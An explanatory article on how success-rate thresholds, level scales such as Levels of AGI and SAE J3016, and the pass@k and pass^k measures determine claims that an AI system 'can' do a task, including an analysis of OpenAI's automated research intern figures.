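# Success-rate thresholds that decide whether an AI system can perform a task

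## What it means to say that a system can do a task

A success-rate threshold is the share of attempts that must succeed before people count an AI system as able to do a task. Such thresholds matter because a language model picks its output partly at random, so an unchanged system may solve a task on one attempt and fail at the same task on the next. Companies, researchers and governments still say that a model can repair software, can help plan a cyberattack or has reached a certain level of autonomy, but they seldom say how often it succeeds.

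People can agree on how often an AI system succeeds at a task and still disagree about whether it can do the task. Suppose an agent (a language model with tools that let it act on a computer over many steps) tries to repair a faulty program ten times from the same starting point and succeeds six times. A researcher who wants to know whether the model can make the repair at all will say it can do the task, and would have said so after a single success. A programmer who reads every repair before accepting it may agree, since rejecting four bad ones takes her little effort. Her manager, who hoped to let the agent repair programs overnight unsupervised, will say it can't. If skilled programmers manage the same repair only four times in ten, a journalist could truthfully write that the agent outperforms them.

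A task is a piece of work with a fixed starting point and a condition for success. An attempt is one complete run of the system on one task, ending in success or failure; an agent that notices a mistake and corrects it is still on the same attempt. The checker is whatever decides whether the attempt succeeded: a test, a program, another model or a person. Lax automatic tests might pass six attempts when a careful reviewer would pass only four of them. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools and manages its steps. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a government-backed review by outside experts, gives the example of a calculator app that improves a model's arithmetic. The budget is the limit on money, tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), time or attempts.

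The success rate is then the share of attempts that succeed, here 60%, and the threshold is the lowest success rate at which the speaker would say the system "can" do the task. The same *International AI Safety Report* defines capabilities as the range of tasks a system can perform "and how competently" it performs them. A threshold would be part of "how competently", but the definition doesn't specify one.

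A success rate may describe one task or an average over a set of tasks, and an average doesn't show whether an agent always fails the same tasks or succeeds at tasks only some of the time. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) illustrates this with an invented agent that attempts each of ten tasks four times. At first, the agent solves nine tasks on every attempt and the tenth on none, for an average of 90%. Its average could fall to 60% because it now solves six tasks every time and the other four never. It could also fall to 60% because the agent still solves each of the nine tasks on some attempts but none of them on all four, succeeding on 24 of those 36 attempts. The paper therefore reports a floor, the share of tasks that the agent solves on every attempt, and a ceiling, the share that it solves at least once. (Pass^k and pass@k are the general measures of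 this sort.) The floor and ceiling are both 60% in the first case, but 0% and 90% in the second.

A user can learn which six tasks to hand to one of these agents, but has to check the other's work on every task, although running it again will often help. Real models show both kinds of loss. In the paper, the ceiling fell for all 13 models on a version of the tasks called the compound, and five of the models also became less reliable.

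In this paper, a model "can do" a task if it succeeds once in four attempts. Other researchers use far lower thresholds. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025), which compares two ways of training models to reason, reserves the word "accuracy" for success in a single attempt and treats a question as within a model's reach if the chance of success exceeds a small cut-off, typically between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) requires the chance to exceed zero by a definite margin, to exclude lucky guesses. It also gives a rule for cases with no successes: if 128 attempts all fail, the true success rate is below about 3/128, or 2.3%, with 95% confidence.

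Suppose a model solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average. It counts as having the capability if the cut-off is 1 in 1,000, but not if it is 1 in 100. A tester who makes 128 attempts will see no successes about 77% of the time.

### Luck and ability

Philosophers were asking whether one success in 500 counts as ability in people long before language models existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010, last major revision 2025) reports an example from Anthony Kenny (1975): "A hopeless darts player may, once in a lifetime, hit the bull". According to Kenny, the player cannot repeat the throw because he never had the ability to hit the bull. If he is right, doing something does not prove that one is able to do it.

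Kenny's second example bears even more directly on success rates. Someone drawing blind from a pack of cards can pick a card that is either red or black, but she cannot pick a red one on request, even though she will draw red half the time. A person may thus succeed 50% of the time without having any ability, if nothing she does influences the result. In Alfred Mele's terms, a person who rolls a six with a fair die had a "simple" ability to do so, but an "intentional" ability requires some degree of control.

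A success rate is little evidence of skill unless we know what rate chance alone would produce. Getting six out of ten yes-or-no questions right is almost no evidence, since a fair coin would get six or more right about 38% of the time. But if a system repairs a program in six out of ten attempts, that is strong evidence of skill, because random typing would almost never repair one.

Educational testing has a formal version of the same point, and *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) proposes it as one of several theories that AI testers might adopt. In a "cognitive diagnostic model" the test-taker either has or lacks each of the skills that a question calls for. The question 3 + 4 − 1 calls for addition and subtraction. Then

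P(correct) = 1 − *s* for someone with the skills, and *g* for someone without them,

where *s* is the chance of a slip and *g* the chance of a lucky guess. A 60% success rate fits a master who slips 40% of the time. It equally fits a bungler whose guesses come off 60% of the time. The numbers by themselves do not choose between them, which is why the paper asks evaluators to state the theory of capability they are working with.

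Critics dispute Kenny's verdict on the darts player, but part of the disagreement disappears once we separate general ability from specific ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the distinction with a tennis player, who has the specific ability to serve when she is standing on the service line with a racquet and ball, but only the general ability when she is miles from any court. Everyone accepts that one fluke doesn't show a general ability. The dispute is about whether it shows that the player had the specific ability on that occasion.

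Matthew Mandelkern argues in *Chance, Ability, and Control* (2024) that anyone who tries to do something and succeeds was able to do it on that occasion, even without real control. His example is Susie, a five-year-old who hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws. Asked for the chance that Susie will be able to hit it at three o'clock, people find 0.1% the obvious answer, which is exactly the chance that she will hit it. If ability required real control, the right answer would be zero, because everyone knows that Susie has none.

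If we apply this to the agent, the 60% is the probability that it can do the repair on its next attempt. That reading is sensible, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide today whether to buy the agent. Buyers, regulators and the writers of launch announcements want to know whether the agent has the general ability, and answering that requires a threshold again.

### Ability as a share of possible cases

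On the oldest analysis of the general sense of "can", a person is able to do something if she would do it when she tried. This analysis has trouble accounting for ordinary fallibility. Suppose a good golfer tries to sink an easy putt and misses. It is false that she would have sunk it if she had tried, because she did try, yet she surely has the ability. By the same analysis, an agent that succeeds in six of ten attempts would have the ability in those six and lack it in the other four.

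Romy Jaster's *Agents' Abilities* (2020) keeps the link between trying and succeeding but doesn't require success every time. On her "success view", an agent is able to do something if and only if it does so in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which it intends to. She calls this proportion the modal success rate and distinguishes it from the track record, the share of actual attempts that succeeded, which is only evidence of the modal success rate. For example, a buyer who has seen a system's track record from ten runs on one faulty program still needs to know how well it would do on programs written next month.

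According to Jaster, context determines how high a success rate is sufficient, just as it determines who counts as tall. Someone who has driven once or twice may truthfully say that she can drive when a car has to be moved across an empty car park, and truthfully deny it when the car has to cross a crowded city, even though her driving skill is the same in both cases.

Jaster also points out that abilities vary in achievement, the quality of what the person produces, as well as in reliability. She offers a toy formula for combining the two, SR = (*m* × R) + (*n* × A), where R is reliability, A is achievement, and the weights *m* and *n* shift with the context. Sometimes the average performance matters, sometimes the best, and for an emergency doctor it may be the worst. Most AI tests ignore achievement because they grade only "pass" or "fail", which gives an elegant repair the same mark as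 one that barely runs.

Jaster's book does not give a success rate above which someone can be said to be able to do something. If Jaster is right, no single rate exists because the threshold depends on context, and a person who says "can" without hinting at a context has left out part of the statement.

### A conditional account for machine learning models

Jaster's account concerns people and animals, who have intentions. For machine learning models, *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a definition from the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". Harding and Sharadin's full account has four parts.

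1. Somebody fixes what counts as the task and what counts as success. For adding two-digit numbers, the cases are pairs of numbers and success is the correct sum.
2. There must be at least one set of background conditions under which the model does well. Conditions include the wording of the prompt, the way the software samples the output, and the tools. Failure under one prompt shows a poor performance under that prompt, and the competence may still be there.
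3. Under those conditions the model must succeed reliably, over a range of cases. A program that emits random words will some day emit the right answer to any question, and nobody would credit it with knowing anything.
4. Only outputs on which the model "tries" count. Harding and Sharadin mean this thinly: the best explanation of the output is that it aims at the task. They propose a test. Change 23 + 34 to 24 + 34 and the answer should change; replace "plus" with "the sum of" and it should stay put.

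The fourth part deals with coincidence. A model told to answer 57 to whatever comes next will be correct if it is then asked for 23 + 34, but it will not have added anything. The same part explains why a model trained to refuse requests for hate speech keeps the capability. The model stops trying, but it would still succeed if a cleverly written prompt got it to try. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) independently support the second part, arguing that evaluators too readily overlook auxiliary factors that can make a model fail at something it is competent to do.

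In *Graded Abilities and Action Fragility*, David Storrs-Fox (2023) raises an objection to Jaster's view and others like it that also applies to success-rate thresholds for AI systems. Suppose Emma always succeeds in taking a sweet from a bowl if she tries, but occasionally gets distracted before trying. She succeeds in 100% of her tries, yet her ability is slightly less than perfect. An account that looks only at tries cannot distinguish her ability from a perfect one.

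With agents the gap could be large. Leaving aside successes by coincidence,

success rate = P(tries) × P(succeeds, given that it tries).

Suppose that in its four failed runs the agent began rewriting some other part of the program. Then it tried the repair in 60% of the runs and succeeded every time it tried, so on a strict reading of the conditional it is perfect at the repair. An agent that tried in all ten runs and failed in four would have the same overall success rate but a much lower conditional one. The difference matters to an engineer, since a better prompt may well keep the first agent on task, but not to the manager with the overnight plan, who wakes up to four broken programs either way. Harding and Sharadin partly concede the point, advising caution about models that try on only a narrow range of cases. They also think it worth reporting how often a model tries, but separately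 from the capability.

Because the phrase "at least one set of background conditions" lets one good prompt establish a capability, failed prompts can never quite rule one out, however many there are. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that, in practice, testers find it very hard to be sure a capability is absent because success depends so heavily on the examples chosen and on how the user asks. "Reliably" still has no numerical threshold. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the required reliability varies with the capability, and that a single success may be cause for concern if the capability is harmful.

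### A locksmith and a surgeon

Most people would say that a surgeon can do an operation if it succeeds 95% of the time. They would hesitate to say that a locksmith can open safes whose owners have forgotten the combination if she opens one in twenty.

Kenny's worry about flukes does not apply to the locksmith who succeeds only 5% of the time. A dial with three numbers from 0 to 99 has a million combinations, so she does fifty thousand times better than a single blind guess and must have some skill. Perhaps one safe in twenty is an old model that she opens every time, and she can open no others. Or perhaps she has a 5% chance of opening any safe on each visit. In that second case, she lacks the capability on Harding and Sharadin's account, since she tries every time and mostly fails, unless there are conditions (say, a silent room and a week instead of an hour) under which she would open nearly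 all of them. Mandelkern would put the chance that she can open the safe on today's visit at 5%. For Jaster, whether she has the ability depends on who is asking. It may be enough for an owner who loses an hour by letting her try and will otherwise have to drill through the door. A bank that fears an equally skilled burglar should consider repeated visits, because twenty undisturbed nights, each with an independent 5% chance, give a 64% chance that the burglar opens the safe.

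The surgeon, who succeeds 95% of the time, can perform the operation on every account, but she may still be unfit to do so. If her colleagues complete the same operation safely 999 times in 1,000, she fails fifty times as often as they do, and the hospital should stop her even though she is able to perform it. If her patients would otherwise die within the week and other surgeons save half of them, 95% is excellent. Her rate also depends on which patients she accepts, since a surgeon who sends difficult cases elsewhere will have a better record than one who takes every case. Even at 95%, she has only about a 36% chance of completing twenty operations without a failure, so the locksmith is more likely to succeed at least once in twenty tries than she is to succeed in all twenty.

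In all these cases, the claim that a system "can" do a task is true or false only after someone specifies a success rate, a set of conditions and a purpose. People most often leave out the purpose. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, contrasts an autopilot, which may be equally useless at any success rate short of many nines after the decimal point, with scientific breakthroughs, where any success at all could transform a field and a higher success rate is a bonus. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* makes the related point that the same kind of test carries a different weight in health care or criminal justice than in film recommendation. A complete statement about the agent would be roughly that, with these tools and for at most two dollars an attempt, it repairs this program in about 60% of attempts, as judged by these tests, and that this is good enough for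 a programmer who reviews each repair.

Claims about what an AI system can do fall into four main kinds, according to their purpose. A capability claim is that a system can produce a result under stated conditions, as when a researcher says that a model can make a given repair. An autonomy claim is that people can leave a system to do a task without checking each result, which is the assurance a manager wants before handing work over to it. A risk claim is that a system can, or cannot, do something dangerous. A bank makes a similar judgment when it decides whether a thief could open its safe. A readiness claim is that a system is good enough for a stated use, which is also what a hospital must decide about a surgeon before letting them operate.

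## What published level definitions say about success rates

Many researchers and companies rate AI systems by level instead of listing what each system can do. Few definitions of these levels include a success rate, even though each level combines many claims that a system "can" do something. Most scales define a level by how a system compares with people or by how much supervision it needs. On either kind of scale, a system can be at the same level whether it succeeds 30% or 99% of the time.

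### Ranks among people

The best-known scale comes from *Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023), which grades AI systems by their rank among skilled adults. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI with a human breadth of ability.) *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), which builds on the scale, lists the cut-offs: a Competent system reaches at least the 50th percentile, an Expert system the 90th and a Virtuoso system the 99th. An Emerging level lies below these three and a Superhuman level above them. A system can hold a level in general or for one narrow kind of task. For example, the chess computer Deep Blue counts as a narrow Virtuoso. The levels don't specify a number of attempts or a budget.

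A percentile is a rank among people, whereas a success rate is a share of attempts. If everyone takes the same test, then

percentile of a system with success rate *s* = share of people whose success rate is *s* or lower.

So we can't infer *s* from the percentile unless we know how well the people did. Suppose a hundred accountants each look for the fraud in twenty sets of books, and the median accountant finds it in six. A system that also finds six is at the 50th percentile and qualifies as Competent, though it fails 70% of the time. If the accountant at the 90th percentile finds nine, a system can qualify as Expert and still fail 55% of the time. On routine work, a system can succeed almost every time and not qualify as Competent. If the median accountant enters 98% of invoices correctly, for example, a system that enters 95% correctly falls short. Real tests can also have low medians.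 In some years, the median score in the Putnam, a mathematics competition for North American undergraduates, has been zero or one out of 120.

The missing number of attempts can also change a system's level. Suppose the system has a 30% chance of finding each fraud, independently of the others, so that it typically finds six. If its developer runs the whole test ten times and reports the highest score, there is a 70% chance that this score is nine or more, which would raise the system from Competent to Expert even though the model hasn't changed.

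A system's rank also depends on whom it is compared with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a more recent framework, proposes comparing AI with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education and do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. This specifies some conditions that the older scale leaves open. But most adults can't program, so a system that solved one programming problem in twenty would outrank most of this sample but hardly any professional programmers.

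*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten equally weighted areas, including mathematics, working memory and speed, and a total score of 100% signifies AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

GPT-5's total score of 57% measures how much of human cognition the system covers, not how often it succeeds within each area. GPT-5 earned all ten points for mathematics and none for long-term memory storage, so a user who gave it algebra would have had a very different experience from one who expected it to remember last week's conversation. A later system could score 90% and still have no long-term memory storage. For success within each area, the definition uses a person as the standard and gives no rate.

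Morris and colleagues intended their levels to describe capability only. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for agents, they did not require real-world deployment, because legal, ethical and safety concerns may keep a technically able system out of use. They also put autonomy on a separate scale, which *On the Evaluation of Engineering Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) lists as tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. A system at their Expert capability level may therefore still need human supervision.

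### Levels of supervision

Scales of autonomy mostly follow a standard for cars, SAE J3016, from the Society of Automotive Engineers. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises its six levels. At Level 0 the driver does everything. At Level 3 the car drives itself under certain conditions, but the driver must be ready to take over. At Level 4 the car needs no driver under specific conditions, and at Level 5 it needs no driver anywhere.

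The standard for driving automation sets no reliability figure for any level. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the car to do, so a car that crashes every thousand miles could share Level 4 with one that crashes every ten million miles. This makes sense because the standard exists to define who is supposed to be driving, but judging how well the car drives requires other evidence.

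Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt the levels of car automation to AI agents. An agent at their level A.3 can perform "the majority of tasks" independently but relies on a person for critical decisions, and an agent at A.5 can perform all tasks without oversight. "The majority of tasks" describes how many tasks the agent covers, not a success rate above 50%. An agent that succeeds at every task only some of the time may also qualify, depending on what "can perform" means.

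They also suggest measuring the complexity of an agent's goals by the length of the tasks it can "reliably perform", but give no figure for "reliably". Their only numerical cut-offs, in a footnote, are for "empowerment", a measure from 0 to 1 of how far an agent can influence its surroundings. An agent that scores above 0.67 has comprehensive impact. An empowerment score can't replace a success rate, because an agent that deletes databases has as much influence on them as one that repairs them.

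*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role, which changes from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and observer as autonomy increases. It treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a developer could give a poor agent the highest level by removing the buttons that let the user interrupt it. The level therefore isn't evidence that removing the buttons was wise, though this isn't a flaw in the scale.

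OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. "Outperform" compares the systems with humans but sets no minimum success rate, and "most" refers to the share of work covered. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that the company was also using five internal levels: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations. Reasoners solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools. Agents can act on a user's behalf for several days, but Bloomberg's account included no success rate for them.

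### Scales that include a threshold

Two related proposals from 2025 include the threshold in the definition of a level. One of them, *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, sorts tests into families, such as reasoning, memory and tool use, and sets a threshold θ(*f*, ℓ) for each family *f* and level ℓ. An agent's score in a family is its worst result on any set of tests in that family, with fixed resources, and it must meet the threshold in every family to reach the level. For example, an agent that scores 0.90, 0.85 and 0.40 on three sets of tool-use tests averages 0.72, but its tool-use score is 0.40, so it fails if the threshold is 0.60.

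*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) gives numeric thresholds. Its lowest level, for fixed automation, requires a score of at least 0.95 on scripted workflows. The next level, for agents built on language models, requires only 0.5 on bounded tasks, but the agent must also use at least three tools with 60% success when conditions shift mildly. The required score falls as the level rises because the tasks get harder, so even an exact threshold means little unless the tasks are specified. Higher levels depend mainly on whether the system keeps improving itself. The thresholds are defaults that each field may tighten, and the definitions don't explain why bounded tasks require 0.5 rather than 0.7.

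| Scale | Success rate | Attempts and budget | Reference group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | None; uses percentiles | None | Skilled adults |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | None in the definition; scores ten areas | None in the definition | A well-educated adult |
| *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* | Compares with measured human results | Same instructions and tools for people and AI | Adults with upper secondary education |
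| OpenAI's charter | None | None | Humans, across most paid work |
| OpenAI's five levels, as reported | None | Several days of action for agents | People with doctorates, for reasoners |
| SAE J3016 | None | None | None |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | None; "majority of tasks" at A.3 | None | None |
| Feng and colleagues | None | None | None |
| *The Geometry of Benchmarks* | A threshold for each family of tests | Fixed resources | Set scores instead of people |
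| *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* | 0.95, 0.5 and 60% at the lowest levels | Improvement per unit of resources at higher levels | Set scores instead of people |

### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had met its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system able to do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had set the goal in October 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. The definition contains no success rate, so outsiders cannot tell what results would meet the goal.

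Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that when OpenAI made the announcement, its chief scientist also called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. To decide how seriously to take that call, people need to know what the intern can be trusted to do.

OpenAI published data on how often agents succeeded at tasks that researchers gave them. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would need to do them, leaving out those with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention.

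OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, estimates how often agents finish tasks without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI used an updated method for this comparison and cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate.

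Whether OpenAI has its intern depends on what "able" means. If one success in many attempts is enough, OpenAI almost certainly has one. Even if agents finished only 1% of the tasks that take a person several days, they would have a more than 99% chance of at least one success in 500 attempts.

The claim is also plausible if success with human help counts, as "under human direction" suggests. Agents finished 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided. If more than half of the successes on these tasks in October still needed an intervention, over 70% of the tasks would have succeeded. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different months and methods. It also covers only tasks of up to one working day, while the definition extends to a few days.

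If "able" means finishing more than half the time without help, the published figures count against the claim that an agent can work like an intern left alone for several days. Agents succeeded less than 50% of the time on tasks of two to four hours and did worse on tasks of four to eight hours, and there is no reason to expect them to do better on tasks of several days. They fall further short if a supervisor requires 80%.

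The kind of task matters as much as its length. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. With a threshold of 75%, the intern can do only the first kind of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported the lower figure as a 75% failure rate.

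OpenAI's definition covers only well-defined tasks, but researchers surely delegate some vague ones too, so agents might do better on the well-defined tasks alone. However, the researchers chose which tasks to delegate, and probably kept back many that they expected an agent to do badly. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the rise from March to October, as could stronger models.

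The word "intern" also implies a comparison with people, but OpenAI's September post gives no figures for human interns. Few supervisors would expect an intern to work for three days without asking a question. If interns finished 40% of the same tasks unaided, the agents' results would look fairly good. OpenAI's evidence supports a capability claim about an agent with an attentive supervisor, but not an autonomy claim, even at a threshold of 50%.

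Anthropic, a rival company, publishes the share of its AI research and development work that its model Claude "led". The Rundown AI reports that this share was 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The share is weighted by human working time, so it could rise because people gave Claude more to do, even if Claude failed just as often. It therefore measures something different from the 46% figure, and comparing the two can't show which company is ahead.

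### In-house results and benchmark forecasts

OpenAI's data also led to an argument about forecasts. Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who had already questioned predictions of runaway AI progress in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), compared the company's results with benchmark estimates based on time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a system is expected to complete at a stated success rate. The evaluation organisation METR measures it mostly on software and research tasks.

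In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons at 80% success. For matched models, he found that benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. For the best models of September 1, the benchmark-based estimate was 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's in-house figure, which implies an in-house horizon of about 12 minutes.

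The twelve-minute figure is compatible with the description of an intern that takes on work lasting days, because the length of task the agents can do depends on the success rate required. They complete tasks of about twelve minutes four times out of five, and they also complete nearly half of tasks that take two to four hours, at least ten times as long.

Naam considers three objections to his comparison, two of which concern his measure and his choice of data. The first is that he uses the wrong measure. He derives the benchmark horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, and an error in the conversion would affect every ratio. The second is that Anthropic may be far ahead. Naam uses little of its data because, he complains, the company hasn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. A lead for Anthropic might explain part of the 133-fold gap,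 which involves the best models available, but it could hardly explain the 33-fold gap, which compares like with like.

The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. Researchers sometimes ask for things that nobody could deliver, such as a fix for a fault that lies in someone else's system. If a share *q* of the tasks is impossible, then

measured success rate = (1 − *q*) × success rate on the possible tasks.

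If *q* is 10%, a measured success rate of 46% would mean 51% on the tasks that somebody could do, which is a small difference. But to reach a measured 80%, an agent would have to succeed at 89% of the possible tasks, and if *q* were above 20% at every length, even a perfect agent would never reach 80%. The in-house horizon at 80% may therefore be short partly because people ask for some tasks that nobody could do. OpenAI could check this by giving skilled researchers a sample of the tasks that agents failed.

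Differences between kinds of work could explain much of the rest. METR (2026) cautioned in January that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for its usual tasks, a bigger gap than Naam's 33-fold one. Naam suspects that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer has to be able to grade them. If so, both sets of numbers may be accurate for their own tasks, but it would be a mistake to read a benchmark horizon as a forecast of performance in an office.

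### The case for leaving the rate out

The people who design level scales have reasons for leaving out success rates. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024), which defines three levels, acknowledges that its definitions are abstract and justifies them as "theoretical guidelines" for a field at an early stage. On this view, levels give people a rough common reference. A single required success rate for every task would be arbitrary, because the rate that suffices depends on the context, as Jaster argues about ability in general. It might also do harm, because developers would tune their systems to meet it and lose interest in improving them further.

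This defence works when systems are far apart in ability. AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, clearly belongs on a different level from a program that has just learned the rules, even without a specified success rate. Levels also help lawmakers discuss what they would do about a more autonomous system before one exists, and an exact threshold would add little to that discussion.

The defence is much weaker once somebody announces that a system has reached a level, because the date then depends on the missing success rate. OpenAI's unaided success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks rose by about 3.3 percentage points a month between March and October. Assuming the rise was steady and continues at the same pace, the agents would have passed 25% around April 2026 and would pass 80% in the late summer of 2027. Two people using the same definition and data could therefore disagree by well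 over a year about when the level was reached.

Scales can avoid this without setting one threshold for everybody. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* allows a different threshold for each family of tests, and the Kardashev-style scale lets each field tighten its defaults. Morris and colleagues' levels could stay as they are if anyone claiming that a system has reached one also reported the success rate, the number of attempts, the budget and the tasks. OpenAI already reports some of this information when it states that agents finished 46% of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks without help. A research manager can learn more from that figure than from the word "intern".

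## Success at least once and success every time: pass@k and pass^k

OpenAI's figure of 46% for tasks finished without help is an average, so it doesn't show whether agents would finish the same tasks if they tried again. To find out, testers run an agent several times on each task and report pass@k and pass^k alongside the average success rate.

Suppose a system has a fixed chance *p* of succeeding in any one attempt at a task, and the attempts don't affect each other. Then, for that task,

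pass@1 = *p*

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^k = *p*ᵏ

Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") is the chance that all *k* succeed. For a set of tasks, testers calculate each measure for every task and then average across tasks.

An agent that repairs a faulty program in 60% of attempts has a pass@8 of 99.9% and a pass^8 of 1.7%. Someone who says an agent "can" do a task after one success in eight attempts will therefore almost always disagree about this agent with someone who requires all eight to succeed. The choice of *k* also matters, since the same agent has a pass^2 of 36%.

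### Finding one program that works

Pass@k comes from research on models that write code. Kulal and colleagues used it in 2019 to judge translations from pseudocode into programs. Its best-known early use is in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which tested Codex, an OpenAI model, on 164 hand-written programming problems. Unit tests checked each solution by running it on sample inputs and comparing its outputs with the correct ones. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each, and 70.2% when one success in 100 attempts was enough.

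Three of the problems show where the extra successes come from. Codex had a 90% chance of solving the first in a single attempt, 17% for the second and 0.5% for the third. With a hundred attempts at those rates, it would almost certainly solve the second problem at least once and would have a 39% chance of solving the third.

Pass@k suits code because a failed program does no damage and unit tests can identify one that works. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k is the score obtained when an oracle with knowledge of the tests chooses among the attempts. A user with 100 programs and no such tests has to choose one another way, such as best-of-n selection, which usually gives a lower score.

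Pass@k can also reward guessing. On a multiple-choice question with four options, blind guesses have a pass@8 of 90%.

The model's best settings also depend on *k*. Temperature controls how random a model's output is, so a higher temperature produces more varied attempts. For a smaller version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A company that publishes its best pass@1 and its best pass@100 may be describing two differently configured systems.

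### Serving every customer

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where a customer who wants a refund won't ask eight times and keep the best result. The benchmark tests customer-service agents on 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions the agent can't see, such as to return a water bottle and exchange two other items for the cheapest version. The agent has to question the customer, follow the company's written policy and use tools to change the records. It succeeds if the final database matches the single correct outcome and the agent's messages contain any information the customer needed.

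The strongest model tested, GPT-4o, succeeded in about 61% of attempts on the shop's tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%. Current models do much better on τ-bench, so these figures are now useful mainly as history and as an early example of how much the two measures can differ.

### Estimating the measures from a limited number of attempts

Nobody can observe *p* directly. A tester makes *n* attempts at a task, counts *c* successes and has to estimate the rest. The standard estimators are

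pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k ≈ C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. To see why they work, imagine writing each attempt on a card and drawing *k* cards at random without putting any back. C(*c*, *k*) counts the draws that contain only successes, so dividing it by the number of all possible draws gives the chance that every drawn attempt succeeded. Similarly, C(*n* − *c*, *k*) counts the draws that contain only failures, and any other draw includes at least one success.

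The estimator draws attempts without replacement, so it counts each success at most once in a set of *k*. Raising the observed success rate to the power *k* amounts to drawing with replacement, which can count the same success several times. Suppose an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts and the tester wants pass^8. The estimator gives C(8, 8) / C(10, 8), which is 1/45, or 2.2%, because only one of the 45 possible sets of eight attempts avoids both failures. Raising the success rate to the eighth power gives 0.8⁸, or 16.8%.

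The estimator that gave 2.2% is correct on average, though a single estimate can be far off. The tester doesn't know the agent's true success rate. If it is 80%, the true pass^8 is 16.8%, and ten attempts will sometimes produce nine or ten successes, for which the estimator gives 20% or 100%. Over many repetitions of the test, its estimates average 16.8%, whereas the shortcut averages 28.7%. The shortcut overstates pass^k on average because a high power exaggerates lucky results more than it shrinks unlucky ones.

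For pass@k, by contrast, the shortcut gives an estimate that is too low. With 2 successes in 10 attempts, the estimator gives a pass@5 of 77.8%, while the shortcut, 1 − 0.8⁵, gives 67.2%. Chen and colleagues, who prove that the estimator is unbiased, found that the shortcut is still too low when *n* is more than five times *k*. The two methods converge as the number of attempts grows. With 800 successes in 1,000 attempts, the estimator gives a pass^8 of 16.7% and the shortcut gives 16.8%.

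An estimate that is right on average can still be imprecise. For a task with a true success rate of 80%, ten attempts give an estimate of pass@1 with a standard deviation (the typical size of the error) of 13 percentage points. The standard deviation for pass^8 is 30 points, because the only possible estimates are 0%, 2.2%, 20% and 100%. Averaging over 100 such tasks would reduce the 30 points to 3. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives an exact formula for the noise in pass@k, but the formula requires the true success rate, so in practice testers have to use the observed rate instead.

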